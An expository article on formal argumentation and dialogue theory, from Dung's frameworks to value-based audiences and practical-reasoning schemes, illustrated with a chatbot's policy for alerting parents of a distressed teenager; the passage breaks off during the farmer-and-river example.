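# Formal argumentation and dialogue for resolving value conflicts in machine decisions

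## Value conflicts, argument graphs and types of dialogue

Formal argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence and logic, studies how a computer can represent arguments, record which of them conflict, and work out which a reasoner can accept together. Related work sets rules for dialogues in which people or programs exchange arguments. Researchers have used both to address value conflicts. A value, in this literature, is a purpose or good, such as life, property or privacy, that an action can promote or demote. A value conflict arises when an action that promotes one value demotes another.

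Suppose that a sixteen-year-old tells ChatGPT that she has been thinking about killing herself, and asks it to tell nobody. Telling her parents would promote her safety and demote her privacy, while keeping her secret would do the reverse. *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the company's procedure for such cases when a teenager's account is linked to a parent's. Software looks for signs of possible self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it finds. If the team sees signs of acute distress, it contacts the parents by email, text message and phone alert, unless they have opted out. OpenAI expects some false alarms but considers them better than failing to alert parents.

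In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote that some of the company's principles conflict, and that for teenagers it puts safety ahead of both privacy and freedom. For adults he described a different balance, with as much freedom as possible short of harm, and with human review of private conversations only for the most critical risks. He added that not everyone would agree. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, since August 2026 the company has automatically moved users its system estimates to be under 18 into a teenage version of the product. The ranking of values applied to a user therefore depends partly on a program's estimate of her age.

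People may object to a decision like this one for different reasons. Some disagreements concern facts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, describes testers who talked openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. Whether the alerts work is a question for more testing, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's view of privacy. Other disagreements concern which values count at all. A critic might want to add trust between parent and child to Altman's list of three values, or might deny that a thirteen-year-old has any claim to privacy against her parents. Still other disagreements concern how the values are ranked. Two people can accept the same facts and the same list of values and still rank safety and privacy in opposite orders.

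In practice the three are mixed. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account earlier but had not told the police, because the activity fell short of its standard of an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Canada's AI minister was disappointed, and Altman later apologised to the town, as the German broadcaster DW (2026) reported. The law scholar Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, responded to the same events by asking for more openness from the companies rather than more reports to the police. This dispute is partly about a factual question, how well anyone can predict violence from a chat log, and the rest is about how much privacy to give up for how much safety. Such decisions are no longer rare. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement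 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon think that better information often would not end a disagreement about what to do, and they take their reasons from two philosophers. Chaïm Perelman, who drew on legal disputes, held that people who oppose each other over a decision have not necessarily made a mistake of logic or calculation. John Searle went further and held that perfectly rational agents with perfect information would still disagree, because their values may differ and each set of values may be rationally acceptable. For example, someone who wants higher taxes may simply prefer equality to economic growth. Searle explained this with what he called direction of fit. Beliefs about the past and present have to fit the world, and there is only one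 world, so a question of fact has a right answer. When people decide what to do, they try to make the world fit their desires, and many futures are open to them.

However, facts sometimes remove a value conflict. If alerts put more teenagers in danger than they rescued, safety and privacy would both be reasons not to send them, and there would be no need to rank the two values. A philosopher who believes that one ranking of values is correct will reject Searle's premise outright, but would still need a way to find that ranking and convince others of it, so the practical problem for the designer of a machine stays much the same.

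### Dung's argumentation frameworks

Most formal work on the problem starts from a short definition by the computer scientist Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. What Dung called an argumentation framework has two parts,

AF = (AR, attacks),

where AR contains all the arguments under discussion, and the relation attacks ⊆ AR × AR records which of them attacks which. One can draw it as a graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow for each attack. Dung deliberately ignored what is inside an argument. Its place among the arrows is all that matters.

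Take three arguments about the teenager's messages:

- A: Alert the parents, because the messages show acute distress.
- B: The messages do not show distress, because she was drafting a monologue for a school play.
- C: She was not drafting a monologue, because she wrote later that there is no play.

B attacks A and C attacks B, so attacks = {(B, A), (C, B)}. Dung uses three definitions to determine which arguments a reasoner can accept together. A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks any member of the set. A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. (Dung calls such an argument "acceptable with respect to" the set.) A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. Three arguments have eight subsets, few enough to check by hand.

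| Set | Conflict-free? | Defends all its members? | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| { } | yes | yes, as it has none | yes |
| {A} | yes | no: nothing in the set attacks B | no |
| {B} | yes | no: nothing in the set attacks C | no |
| {C} | yes | yes: C has no attacker | yes |
| {A, C} | yes | yes: C attacks B, A's only attacker | yes |
| {A, B}, {B, C}, {A, B, C} | no | – | no |

*Preferred extensions as stable models* (2008) describes an admissible set intuitively as "a coherent point of view", and its three-argument example has the same pattern of admissible sets as the one here. Dung called certain admissible sets *extensions*, meaning that a reasoner can accept each as a whole under a stated rule. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. The only one here is {A, C}.

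The *grounded extension* is the cautious alternative. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The empty set defends only arguments without attackers, so F({ }) = {C}. C defends itself and A, so F({C}) = {A, C}. Applying F again gives the same set, F({A, C}) = {A, C}, and this fixed point is the grounded extension. B defeats A until C defeats B, which makes A acceptable again. Dung summed up this principle with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". In this example, the cautious rule and the bolder one both conclude that the parents should be alerted.

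Now replace the factual dispute with the value conflict:

- S: Tell the parents, because that may save her life.
- P: Tell nobody, because she spoke in confidence.

Each argument supports an action that the other rules out, so each attacks the other, giving attacks = {(S, P), (P, S)}. The conflict-free sets are { }, {S} and {P}. All three are admissible, because S and P each attack their only attacker. The preferred extensions are {S} and {P}. The construction of the grounded extension starts from the empty set. Both arguments have an attacker and the empty set attacks nothing, so F({ }) = { } and the grounded extension is empty.

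Dung gave an example with the same structure, known as the Nixon diamond. Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which suggests that he was. A reasoner could settle that conflict by finding out what Nixon believed, but there may be no comparable fact to settle the conflict between S and P. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that a reasoner using grounded semantics can accept neither side of a dilemma, while one using preferred semantics can accept either side but has no reason to choose between them. Combining the preferred extensions does not help. *AFRA* (2018), a paper on frameworks in which attacks can themselves be attacked, gives the two usual ways of doing so. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what belongs to every extension, which in this case is nothing. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever belongs to at least one, which includes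 both S and P, although no one can act on both.

A machine also cannot avoid taking a side by accepting neither argument. This result, an empty extension, is neutral in logic. But if the machine therefore does nothing, the parents are not told, which is the same outcome as accepting P, the argument for privacy.

Sometimes a further argument breaks the tie. Dung opened his paper with a mock quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. One blames the other's government for blocking negotiations, because it refuses to recognise his own. The other replies that the refusal is mutual. These two arguments attack each other, so neither side can win. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist one, which would justify his own government's refusal. Nothing attacks this third argument, so the grounded extension contains both of his arguments. Value conflicts can also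 end this way, if someone finds an objection that one side cannot answer. The hard cases are those in which the parties have run out of such objections and their arguments still attack each other.

Mutual attacks can also produce many preferred extensions. The "25 years later" retrospective on Dung's paper *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* gives an example about two drugs. The arguments for each drug attack each other, as do two arguments about whether the trial behind the second drug had enough evidence. The argument that the evidence was insufficient also attacks the argument for the second drug. These four arguments yield three preferred extensions and an empty grounded extension. Ten mutually attacking pairs, with no attacks between pairs, yield 2¹⁰, or 1,024, preferred extensions.

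The approach described so far is *abstract* argumentation, which takes the arguments and attacks as given. *Structured* argumentation represents the parts of each argument and derives the attacks from them. In ASPIC+, one of the main systems, an argument consists of premises and rules, some strict and some defeasible, meaning that they allow exceptions. In assumption-based argumentation, an argument is a deduction from assumptions that others may challenge. Representing the parts of arguments makes it possible to distinguish kinds of attack. S and P *rebut* each other because their conclusions conflict. An *undercutting* attack targets the link between a reason and its conclusion. For example, someone who grants that the girl wrote the messages but denies that they are evidence of distress undercuts A. The abstract approach is simpler and covers more cases, but somebody has to supply the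 graph, and two people who draw different arrows from the same conversation may get different extensions. Structured methods make that step explicit but require much more detail about premises and rules. Neither approach breaks the tie between S and P unless someone adds a preference.

### Types of dialogue

An argument graph shows arguments that have already been made. People make these arguments in conversation, and whether a move is good depends on the purpose of the conversation. The standard classification of dialogue types comes from a 1995 book by Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe. The table follows Walton's version in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*.

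| Type | Starting situation | What each participant wants | Aim of the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflict of opinions | To persuade the other party | Resolve or clarify the issue |
| Inquiry | Need for proof | To find and verify evidence | Prove or disprove a hypothesis |
| Negotiation | Conflict of interests | To get what they most want | A settlement both can live with |
| Information-seeking | Need for information | To get or give information | Exchange information |
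| Deliberation | Dilemma or practical choice | To coordinate goals and actions | Decide on the best available action |
| Eristic (quarrel) | Personal conflict | To hit out at the opponent | Reveal the deeper basis of the conflict |

Later researchers added a seventh type, discovery, in which the parties look for a hypothesis worth testing. Each type is a model of how that kind of dialogue should go, and real conversations often fit these models loosely.

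Exchange is *adversarial* when each party tries to defeat the other's position. The main example is persuasion dialogue, in which participants bring forward only the information that helps their own side. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, points out that with two participants the dialogue is a zero-sum game, in which one wins exactly when the other loses. Exchange is *consensus-seeking* when the parties share a need to act and look for an option that all of them can accept. The main example is deliberation, in which participants have to disclose their preferences as well as their information, and the best proposal for the group may be nobody's first choice.

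To run any of these dialogues on a computer, a designer specifies which moves are legal at each point, how each move changes the speaker's public commitments, and what counts as an outcome. In Prakken's running example, Paul claims that his car is safe. Olga asks why, and he says that it has an airbag. She concedes this but denies that the airbag makes the car safe, since newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause. Paul answers that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then argues that the car is unsafe because its top speed is high, and Paul withdraws his claim. Olga has won, even though Paul may still believe that his car is safe, because commitments in these systems are public positions and need not match beliefs.

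Persuasion also needs common ground, which can be hard to find in a value conflict. Walton defines rational persuasion as giving a valid argument for a claim from premises that the other party already accepts. Olga could use Paul's own beliefs about cars. But suppose an advocate of telling the parents needs the premise that safety outranks privacy. If the opponent rejects that premise, the advocate must either find a further argument for it that the opponent will accept or try another kind of dialogue.

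Dialogues often change type. In Walton's stock example, two agents deliberate about hanging a picture, decide that they need a hammer and a nail, and then negotiate over who fetches which. This negotiation helps the deliberation. Other changes do harm, as when a wage negotiation turns into a quarrel. A group of parents, teenagers and clinicians deliberating about an alert policy might well break off to argue about whether the detection software works. That detour would be useful as long as nobody assumed that winning the factual argument meant the group agreed on the policy.

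Researchers disagree about what to add when S and P still attack each other. One group adds a ranking of values, so that one of the two attacks fails. Others think the ranking itself needs defending, and treat it as another claim that people can attack. Others hope the parties can agree on an action while each keeps their own reasons for it. Some computer scientists would combine the moral rules of several stakeholders, meaning anyone who uses, makes, regulates or is affected by a system. Other proposals are to let two sides debate and a judge decide, or to have a mediator draft a statement that most of a group will endorse. Some designers try to settle the conflict during design, together with the people the result will affect, rather than leave it to the running machine.

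## Ranking values for an audience

One way to break the tie between S, the argument for telling the girl's parents, and P, the argument for keeping her secret, is to ask whom the arguments have to convince. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002) starts with a dispute about income tax. Someone who wants to raise the tax to promote equality can agree that enterprise deserves its reward and still want to raise it. Bench-Capon's explanation is that an argument draws part of its force from the value it promotes, and Dung's graphs contain no information about values.

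Bench-Capon took the idea of ranking values by audience from Perelman, who held that people address an argument to an audience with its own ranking of values. Both sides in a lawsuit may have sound arguments that appeal to different values. The judge has to prefer one of them, and Perelman expected the judge to look to the values that the legislature meant to protect. The judge must then defend that preference to the parties, other judges and the public, as Bench-Capon notes in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003). Bench-Capon and Atkinson give a political example in *Abstract Argumentation and Values* (2009). In the 1980s Margaret Thatcher's Conservative Party wanted to cut income tax for high earners. At party conferences, where most of the audience were high earners, it was enough to argue that people deserve to keep what they earn. Most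 voters did not pay the higher rates, so the party told them that the benefits would trickle down to everyone.

Searle's idea of direction of fit implies that an audience's ranking of values can decide which arguments about action win, but should not decide questions of fact.

### Defeat for an audience

A *value-based argumentation framework*, or VAF, has five parts:

VAF = (AR, attacks, V, val, audiences).

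AR is the set of arguments and attacks is the attack relation, both as in Dung's framework. V is a set of values, and val is a function that maps each argument to the one value it promotes. The fifth part is the set of possible audiences, each of which is a ranking of V, so three values give six possible audiences. The 2002 version had a single ranking as its fifth part. The 2003 version replaced it with the whole set so that one framework could represent everyone in a dispute.

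An argument A *defeats* an argument B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not prefer B's value to A's. If the audience does prefer B's value, the attack fails. An attack between two arguments that promote the same value therefore always succeeds. To find out what an audience accepts, one deletes the attacks that fail and applies Dung's definitions to what remains. For an audience that ranks safety above privacy, P's attack on S fails and S's attack on P succeeds, so the preferred extension is {S}. For an audience with the opposite ranking, it is {P}.

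An audience can also accept both an argument and its attacker if the attack fails. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, use "even though" to express such a pair. For example, we should not lower taxes, because equality matters more, even though lowering them would increase enterprise. The audience cannot act on both arguments, so it acts only on accepted arguments whose own attacks all succeed. This excludes the enterprise argument, because its attack on the equality argument fails.

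Factual arguments get a value of their own, called "fact" in the 2003 paper and "truth" in later papers, and every audience must rank it first. This stops wishes or fears from overriding facts. For example, the reply to the argument that the girl's messages show acute distress was that she was drafting a monologue for a school play. If that reply carried an ordinary value, a parent who put safety first could ignore it and insist on the alert. Similarly, in Bench-Capon and Atkinson's example, preferring comfort to speed doesn't make it possible to take the train during a rail strike.

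### One extension for each audience

Dung's frameworks can have many preferred extensions, or only an empty one. Bench-Capon proved that if no cycle of attacks in a VAF consists entirely of arguments for a single value, each audience has exactly one preferred extension, and it is not empty.

1. Choose an audience and delete every attack that fails for it.
2. Consider any cycle in the original graph. By the condition, it contains at least two values. Let v be the value in the cycle that the audience ranks lowest. Somewhere in the cycle an argument for v attacks an argument for a different value. The audience prefers that other value, so the attack fails, and step 1 has already deleted it. This breaks every cycle.
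3. A finite graph without cycles contains at least one argument that nothing attacks. The audience has to accept all such arguments and reject whatever they defeat. Remove both groups from the graph, and unless it is now empty, further arguments have no attacker left. Repeat until no arguments remain. The audience never had a choice, so there is only one extension, and the first round put something into it.

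A computer can carry out these steps quickly for one audience, though checking every possible ranking may take far longer.

The condition can fail even in a simple choice. Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe two colleagues, Trevor and Katie, travelling to a conference in Paris. Trevor cares most about not being bored on the journey, then about speed, then about comfort. Travelling together would avoid boredom equally well by train or by plane. The arguments for the two options attack each other and promote the same value, so Trevor has two preferred extensions, one for the train and one for the plane.

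Bench-Capon regards a cycle of arguments that all promote the same value as a sign of faulty reasoning, which people should resolve before they argue about what to do. That seems too strict. Telling the girl's parents may save her life, but it may endanger her if they are violent. The arguments for and against telling them both promote safety, so ranking safety against privacy can't decide between them. Bench-Capon could answer that the parties should first find out whether the parents are violent, but a machine may have to act before anyone knows.

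He acknowledges that uncertain facts cause the same trouble. Two contradictory factual claims both have the value "fact", so each defeats the other, and even an audience with a complete ranking can have two extensions. He lets the person who needs persuading believe whichever claim suits them. An argument is therefore sure to persuade them only if it is accepted whichever claim they believe.

The proof also depends on the audience having ranked the values in each cycle against each other, because step 2 requires a lowest value and a higher one next in the cycle. The formal definition in the 2003 paper requires only that preferences be transitive and never run in both directions, so an audience can leave two values unranked. If it leaves safety and privacy unranked, both attacks between S and P succeed, and the dilemma again has two extensions, {S} and {P}. Bench-Capon and colleagues later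 made the requirement explicit. They call an audience with a complete ranking a *specific audience*, claim a unique extension only for specific audiences, and add in a footnote that the result does not hold for audiences in general. With no ranking at all, their definitions reduce to Dung's framework. The theorem therefore helps only people who can rank the values in play. This may exclude many people, since Bench-Capon and colleagues agree with Searle, in the same paper, that people seldom begin a debate with a finished ranking.

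### Arguments that every audience accepts

Different rankings can lead to the same conclusion. Suppose three arguments form a cycle in which a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a. Arguments a and b promote a value V1, and c promotes V2.

| Attack | V1 ranked first | V2 ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| a on b (V1 against V1) | succeeds | succeeds |
| b on c (V1 against V2) | succeeds | fails |
| c on a (V2 against V1) | fails | succeeds |
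| Preferred extension | {a, c} | {b, c} |

If V1 comes first, nothing defeats a, and a defeats b, the only argument that attacks c, so the audience accepts a and c. If V2 comes first, c withstands the attack from b and defeats a, the only argument that attacks b, so the audience accepts b and c. Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it, *subjectively acceptable* if only some do, and *indefensible* if none do. Here c is objectively acceptable, and a and b are subjectively acceptable.

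In a plain Dung framework this cycle would have only the empty extension, so the agreement comes from adding values. The result depends on arguments sharing values. If every argument had its own value, any argument under attack would be rejected under a ranking that put its attacker's value first.

It also depends on everyone ranking V1 against V2. Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, point out that Bench-Capon's claims of objective acceptance leave out values that are equal or incomparable. If someone refuses to rank V1 and V2, all three attacks succeed and the only extension is empty, so this person does not accept c, which was supposed to be acceptable to everybody. Bench-Capon and colleagues treat an incomplete ranking as representing all the complete rankings that agree with it. This suits a person who hasn't made up her mind, who can safely accept c because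 she will accept it whichever way she decides, but it suits less well a person who believes that no ranking of the two values would be right.

### Hal, Carla and the insulin

The main example in the 2002 paper is a dispute that the legal theorists Coleman and Christie had discussed. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before he collapses, he runs to the house of Carla, another diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. The dispute is over whether he was justified and whether he owes her anything. Bench-Capon models it with six arguments and two values, life and property.

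| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| a: Hal is justified, because people may use others' property to save their own lives. | life | d, f |
| b: Hal is justified only if he compensates Carla by replacing the insulin. | property | a, e |
| c: Even if Hal is too poor to pay, he may take it, because nobody should die of poverty. | life | b |
| d: Poverty is no defence to theft, even for a starving person who steals food. | property | c |
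| e: Hal is endangering Carla's life, because she may need the insulin. | life | a |
| f: Nobody should save their own life by endangering someone else's. | life | c |

Suppose first that the audience puts life above property. Then b's attacks on a and e fail, and so does d's attack on c. No attack on e succeeds, so the audience accepts e. Since e defeats a, the only attacker of d and f, the audience accepts those two as well. Then f defeats c, which leaves b with no attacker. The extension is {b, d, e, f}.

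Now suppose the audience puts property first. Then c's attack on b fails, so b is safe, and it defeats both a and e. Without a, nothing defeats d or f, and both defeat c. The extension is {b, d, f}.

Both audiences accept b, d and f, which are objectively acceptable. Only the audience that puts life first accepts e. Neither accepts a or c. Bench-Capon concludes that Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it before Carla needs it, and therefore only if he is able to. People who put life first reach the same verdict as people who put property first because both Hal's and Carla's lives are at stake, and ranking life against property cannot decide between an argument for Hal's life and an argument for Carla's.

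The agreement depends heavily on e. Bench-Capon next supposes that Carla is a pharmacist who does not need insulin herself, and removes e from the graph. The two audiences now disagree because they rank the values differently. The one that puts life first accepts {a, c}, so Hal owes nothing, while the other accepts {b, d, f}.

The choice of arguments and arrows matters just as much. In the 2003 paper, Bench-Capon splits b into two arguments, one that it is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights and another that Hal does not infringe them if he compensates her. When the model contains these two arguments plus the arguments from necessity and poverty, every audience accepts that Hal may take the insulin, whereas no audience accepted this in the six-argument model of 2002. When Bench-Capon adds the argument that Hal is endangering Carla, only an audience that ranks property *above* life still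 accepts that he may take it, because only under that ranking does the property argument that Hal will compensate her defeat the argument from danger. Finally, he adds the fact that Carla has plenty of insulin, which Hal can check before using any. This fact defeats the argument from danger under every ranking, so every audience again accepts that Hal may take the insulin.

An argument is "objectively acceptable" if it is acceptable under every ranking of the values for one particular graph. The 2003 paper explicitly assumes that the disputants agree on which arguments to consider and which attack which. In a public dispute about when a chatbot should alert parents, reaching that agreement might take most of the effort.

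### Several values, and how much of each

The insulin case also shows a problem with the rule that each argument has one value. Bench-Capon assigns b to property, but b attacks e because replacing the insulin would keep Carla alive. Under this assignment, the audience that puts life first accepts both that Hal must replace the insulin and that he is endangering Carla. If b counted as an argument for life whenever an audience put life first, its attack on e would succeed, and both audiences would accept exactly {b, d, f}.

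Kaci and van der Torre let an argument promote several values, or none, which makes defeat harder to define. If one argument promotes equality and its attacker promotes both equality and enterprise, it is unclear whether the second value strengthens the attacker. Kaci and van der Torre think fixes such as counting only an argument's best value are ad hoc. They start by asking what it means to prefer one value to another when each has several arguments behind it. It could mean that every argument for the first value ranks above every argument for the second, that at least one argument for the first ranks above all those for the second, or that every argument for the first ranks above at least one for the second. Once a designer has chosen a reading, an algorithm ranks all the arguments, and that ranking determines defeat.

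The algorithm must still place arguments whose values nobody has ranked. An optimistic version places each argument as high as the stated preferences allow, and a pessimistic version places it as low as they allow. Kaci and van der Torre give an example in which A, B and C promote different values, B and C attack each other, and the only stated preference is for A's value over B's. The optimistic version places C level with A, so C defeats B and the grounded extension is {A, C}. The pessimistic version places C level with B, so B and C defeat each other and the grounded extension is {A}. Whether C is accepted therefore depends on an assumption about a preference that nobody stated. Their method also handles only one audience at a time and leaves out objective and subjective acceptance, which are probably the most useful part of a VAF for people who disagree.

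One can keep Bench-Capon's original rule by splitting an argument with two values into two arguments. Bench-Capon and Atkinson do roughly this when they give Katie one argument for the train based on comfort and another based on company. But a VAF tests each attack separately, so two arguments for lower-ranked values cannot together outweigh one for a higher-ranked value.

A VAF also doesn't represent how much an action promotes a value. If privacy ranks above safety, an argument based on a trivial loss of privacy withstands an attack from one based on a grave danger. Altman's policy for adults, which allows human review of private conversations only for the most critical risks, doesn't fit a single ranking of privacy and safety. A designer would have to split safety into two values, one for critical risks and one for the rest, or change the ranking from case to case.

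Gradual argumentation uses numbers instead. Each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, and a formula raises or lowers it according to the arguments that support or attack it. Choosing the base scores is difficult. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026) derives them from a user's ranking of the arguments themselves. The user can mark one argument as preferred to another, or as *much more* preferred. In the paper's example, a robot feeding a patient must choose a slow or a fast pace. Of the six arguments about the pace, two concern safety (for instance, fast eating carries a small risk of swallowing problems), two concern keeping the patient relaxed, and two concern enjoyment, such as having more time with a visiting niece.

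Suppose that the patient much prefers the safety arguments to those about relaxation, and prefers these in turn to those about enjoyment. An ordinary preference counts as one step and a strong one as three, so starting from 1 the groups lie at distances 1, 4 and 5. With U and L as the highest and lowest scores allowed, and D as the largest distance, the base score of an argument x at distance d(x) is

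score(x) = L + (U − L) × (D − d(x)) / (D − 1).

With U = 0.8 and L = 0.2, the safety arguments start at 0.8, the relaxation arguments at 0.2 + 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.35, and the enjoyment arguments at 0.2. Once the attacks and supports are counted, the slow pace has a strength of 0.54 and the fast pace 0.40, so the robot feeds the patient slowly. When all six arguments start at 0.5, the fast pace wins by 0.505 to 0.5.

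The patient's preferences thus change the decision, as they should, but so do some technical choices. Civit and colleagues generated 30,000 random combinations of preferences and settings for this example and compared three common formulas for computing final strengths. Two of the formulas gave the same pace in 96 to 98 per cent of cases, while the third matched them in only 81 to 85 per cent. So in up to about a fifth of the simulated cases, the robot's feeding pace depended on the programmer's choice of formula, on which the patient had expressed no view.

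In *Audiences and Argument Strength*, Bench-Capon concedes part of the objection. He writes that describing an audience by its values alone is an oversimplification, because people also differ in which authorities they trust, how much risk they will take, and how strongly they dislike losses. A cautious person may choose a sure gain in a lesser value over an uncertain gain in a greater one. He also accepts that an action may promote a value strongly or weakly, but he rejects the idea that one set of scores could serve everybody. Any such set describes one audience on one occasion and needs recalculating for the next. This is a serious problem for a company that has to justify one alert policy to teenagers, parents and clinicians at once, though not for a feeding robot with a single patient.

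### Rankings that change with the context

Bench-Capon grants in his reply that people often reorder their values and may decide the same question differently on different days, which raises another difficulty. A natural defence is to treat each context as an audience, so that the arguments keep their values and only the ranking changes. OpenAI's alerts seem to fit this pattern, if safety comes first for teenagers and privacy comes first for adults outside emergencies.

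Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *From Contexts to Values*, worked out when this defence succeeds. They describe a policy directly, by listing for each context which attacks succeed and which fail. A safety argument might defeat a cost argument during an incident, for example, and fail to defeat it during routine planning. They then ask whether one fixed assignment of values, together with a complete ranking for each context, can reproduce the entire list. They proved that it can if and only if the arguments can be sorted into groups, each standing for one value, that meet four conditions:

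- Attacks within a group succeed in every context.
- In any one context, all attacks from one group on another have the same outcome.
- In any one context, attacks in opposite directions between two groups have opposite outcomes.
- The preferences that these outcomes imply never run in a circle within a context.

They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds such a grouping or shows that none exists. They checked it against exhaustive search on all 547,795 possible cases with three arguments and up to three contexts.

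Some policies fail the test. In Sadowski and Chudziak's worked example, three arguments form a cycle in which x attacks y, y attacks z, and z attacks x. In the first context all three attacks succeed, so y's value does not rank above x's, z's does not rank above y's, and x's does not rank above z's. In a complete ranking, this is possible only if the three arguments share one value. In the second context x's attack on y fails, which requires y's value to rank above x's. No single assignment of values therefore fits both contexts, although each can be fitted separately.

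Random policies also often fail the test. With three arguments, 54.9 per cent of random policies for one context pass, compared with 10.5 per cent of those for two contexts. With five arguments and two contexts, about 0.003 per cent pass. Sadowski and Chudziak warn that these figures do not describe real applications. A policy that people wrote with values in mind should pass far more often. A designer may also care only about which arguments are accepted, and a VAF can sometimes get these right without matching every defeat. When it can do so across several contexts is an open question.

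Much of the difficulty comes from requiring a complete ranking in every context. Suppose a company ranks safety above privacy for teenagers but has no settled view about adults. For teenagers, only S's attack succeeds, so S and P must promote different values. For adults, both attacks succeed, which under a complete ranking means that S and P promote the same value. The policy therefore fails the test, even though it is coherent. If the company could leave safety and privacy unranked for adults, a VAF could represent the policy, and the same change would remove the counterexample with x, y and z. But a single extension would then no longer be guaranteed, and the machine would again have to choose between {S} and {P} for every adult who mentions suicide.

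## Deriving arguments from actions, and arguing about the ranking itself

A value-based argumentation framework takes the arguments, the attacks between them and the possible rankings of values as given. In Bench-Capon's insulin case, changing the list of arguments changed what every audience accepted. A designer therefore needs a systematic way to find the arguments and a way to answer people who think the ranking is wrong.

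### From a goal to an argument

*Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) begins with an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. A man has to be in London at 4.15 and the 2.30 train would get him there on time, so he decides to catch it. He could accept both premises and still not catch the train, because there may be another way to get to London, catching the train may rule out something he would rather do, or the trip may have consequences bad enough to make him give up the goal. Walton treated such reasoning as a presumption that stands until someone asks a *critical question* its defender cannot answer. He listed four: whether there are other ways to reach the goal, whether the action is possible, whether the agent has other goals, and whether the action has other consequences.

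Atkinson and colleagues thought that "goal" covered too much. They imagine someone in Liverpool who wants to catch the 1.30 train to London because a friend there is about to leave for Australia. His reason could be that he wants to be in London by 4.30, that he wants to see his friend, or that friendship requires a farewell. Each reason allows different alternatives. If he has to be in London, he could drive there. If he only has to see his friend, he could go to Heathrow Airport. If what matters is the friendship, a phone call and an apology may be enough. Their scheme therefore separates the resulting state, the goal and the value:

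In circumstances R, do action A, which leads to state S, which achieves goal G, which promotes value V.

For the teenager who asked ChatGPT to keep her secret, R is that her messages show acute distress, A is to send an alert, S is that her parents know, G is that somebody stays with her tonight, and V is safety. The scheme came with sixteen critical questions, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon list a seventeenth, about what other people may do. The questions fall into four groups.

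| Dispute about | Critical questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts (nine questions) | Are the circumstances possible, and are they real? Is the action possible? Are the consequences possible, and would they follow? Is the goal achievable, and would this action achieve it? Does the goal promote the value? Could other people's actions lead to a different state? | She was drafting a monologue, or her parents may ignore the alert. |
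| Alternatives (four) | Is there another way to the same state, to the same goal, or to the same value? Does the action rule out another one that would promote a different value? | A counsellor could phone her. |
| Side effects (three) | Does the action also demote the value behind it? Does it demote another value? Does it promote another value? | Her parents may be violent, or the alert may betray her confidence. |
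| Legitimacy (one) | Is this a value that anyone should promote? | Children have no claim to privacy from their parents. |

The groups overlap somewhat, since whether having a parent in the room promotes safety depends partly on what one means by safety. But the questions help people find out where they disagree. The question about demoting another value produces P, the argument for keeping the girl's secret, as an objection to S, the argument for telling her parents, but none of the seventeen questions is about whether safety outranks privacy.

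### Generating arguments from a model

A program can ask these questions if it has a model of what each action would do. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use a *transition system*, which contains a set of states, the propositions true in each state, and the actions open to each agent. Its transitions are *joint actions*, in which every agent does one thing at the same time. No agent fully controls the outcome, since the company may send an alert that the parents never read. The function τ(q, j) gives the state that follows when the agents perform joint action j in state q. A second function marks the effect of each transition on each value:

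δ(q, q′, v) = +, – or =,

depending on whether moving from q to q′ promotes v, demotes it or leaves it unchanged.

The program can then find arguments by searching the transitions from the present state. If a transition has a plus sign for some value, there is an argument for the agent to do its part in that transition. A minus sign for another value on the same transition gives an objection about side effects. A different action with a plus sign for the same value gives an objection about alternatives. If the agent's action could lead to a different state when others act differently, there is an objection about other people.

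Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate this with a well-known puzzle. A farmer on his way home from market must cross a river with a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds, in a boat that holds him and one of the three. If he leaves them together, the dog will eat the chicken and the chicken will eat the seeds. He cares most about keeping the chicken and the seeds, then about progress, and last about friendship, which he promotes by travelling with his dog. Taking a possession across promotes progress. Returning to an earlier state demotes it, and so does bringing a possession back, but less. These definitions determine which values each of his five possible first moves promotes or demotes.

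| First move | Chicken | Seeds | Progress | Friendship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | = | = | – | = |
| Row alone | – | – | = | = |
| Row the seeds | – | = | + | = |
| Row the dog | = | – | + | + |
| Row the chicken | = | = | + | = |

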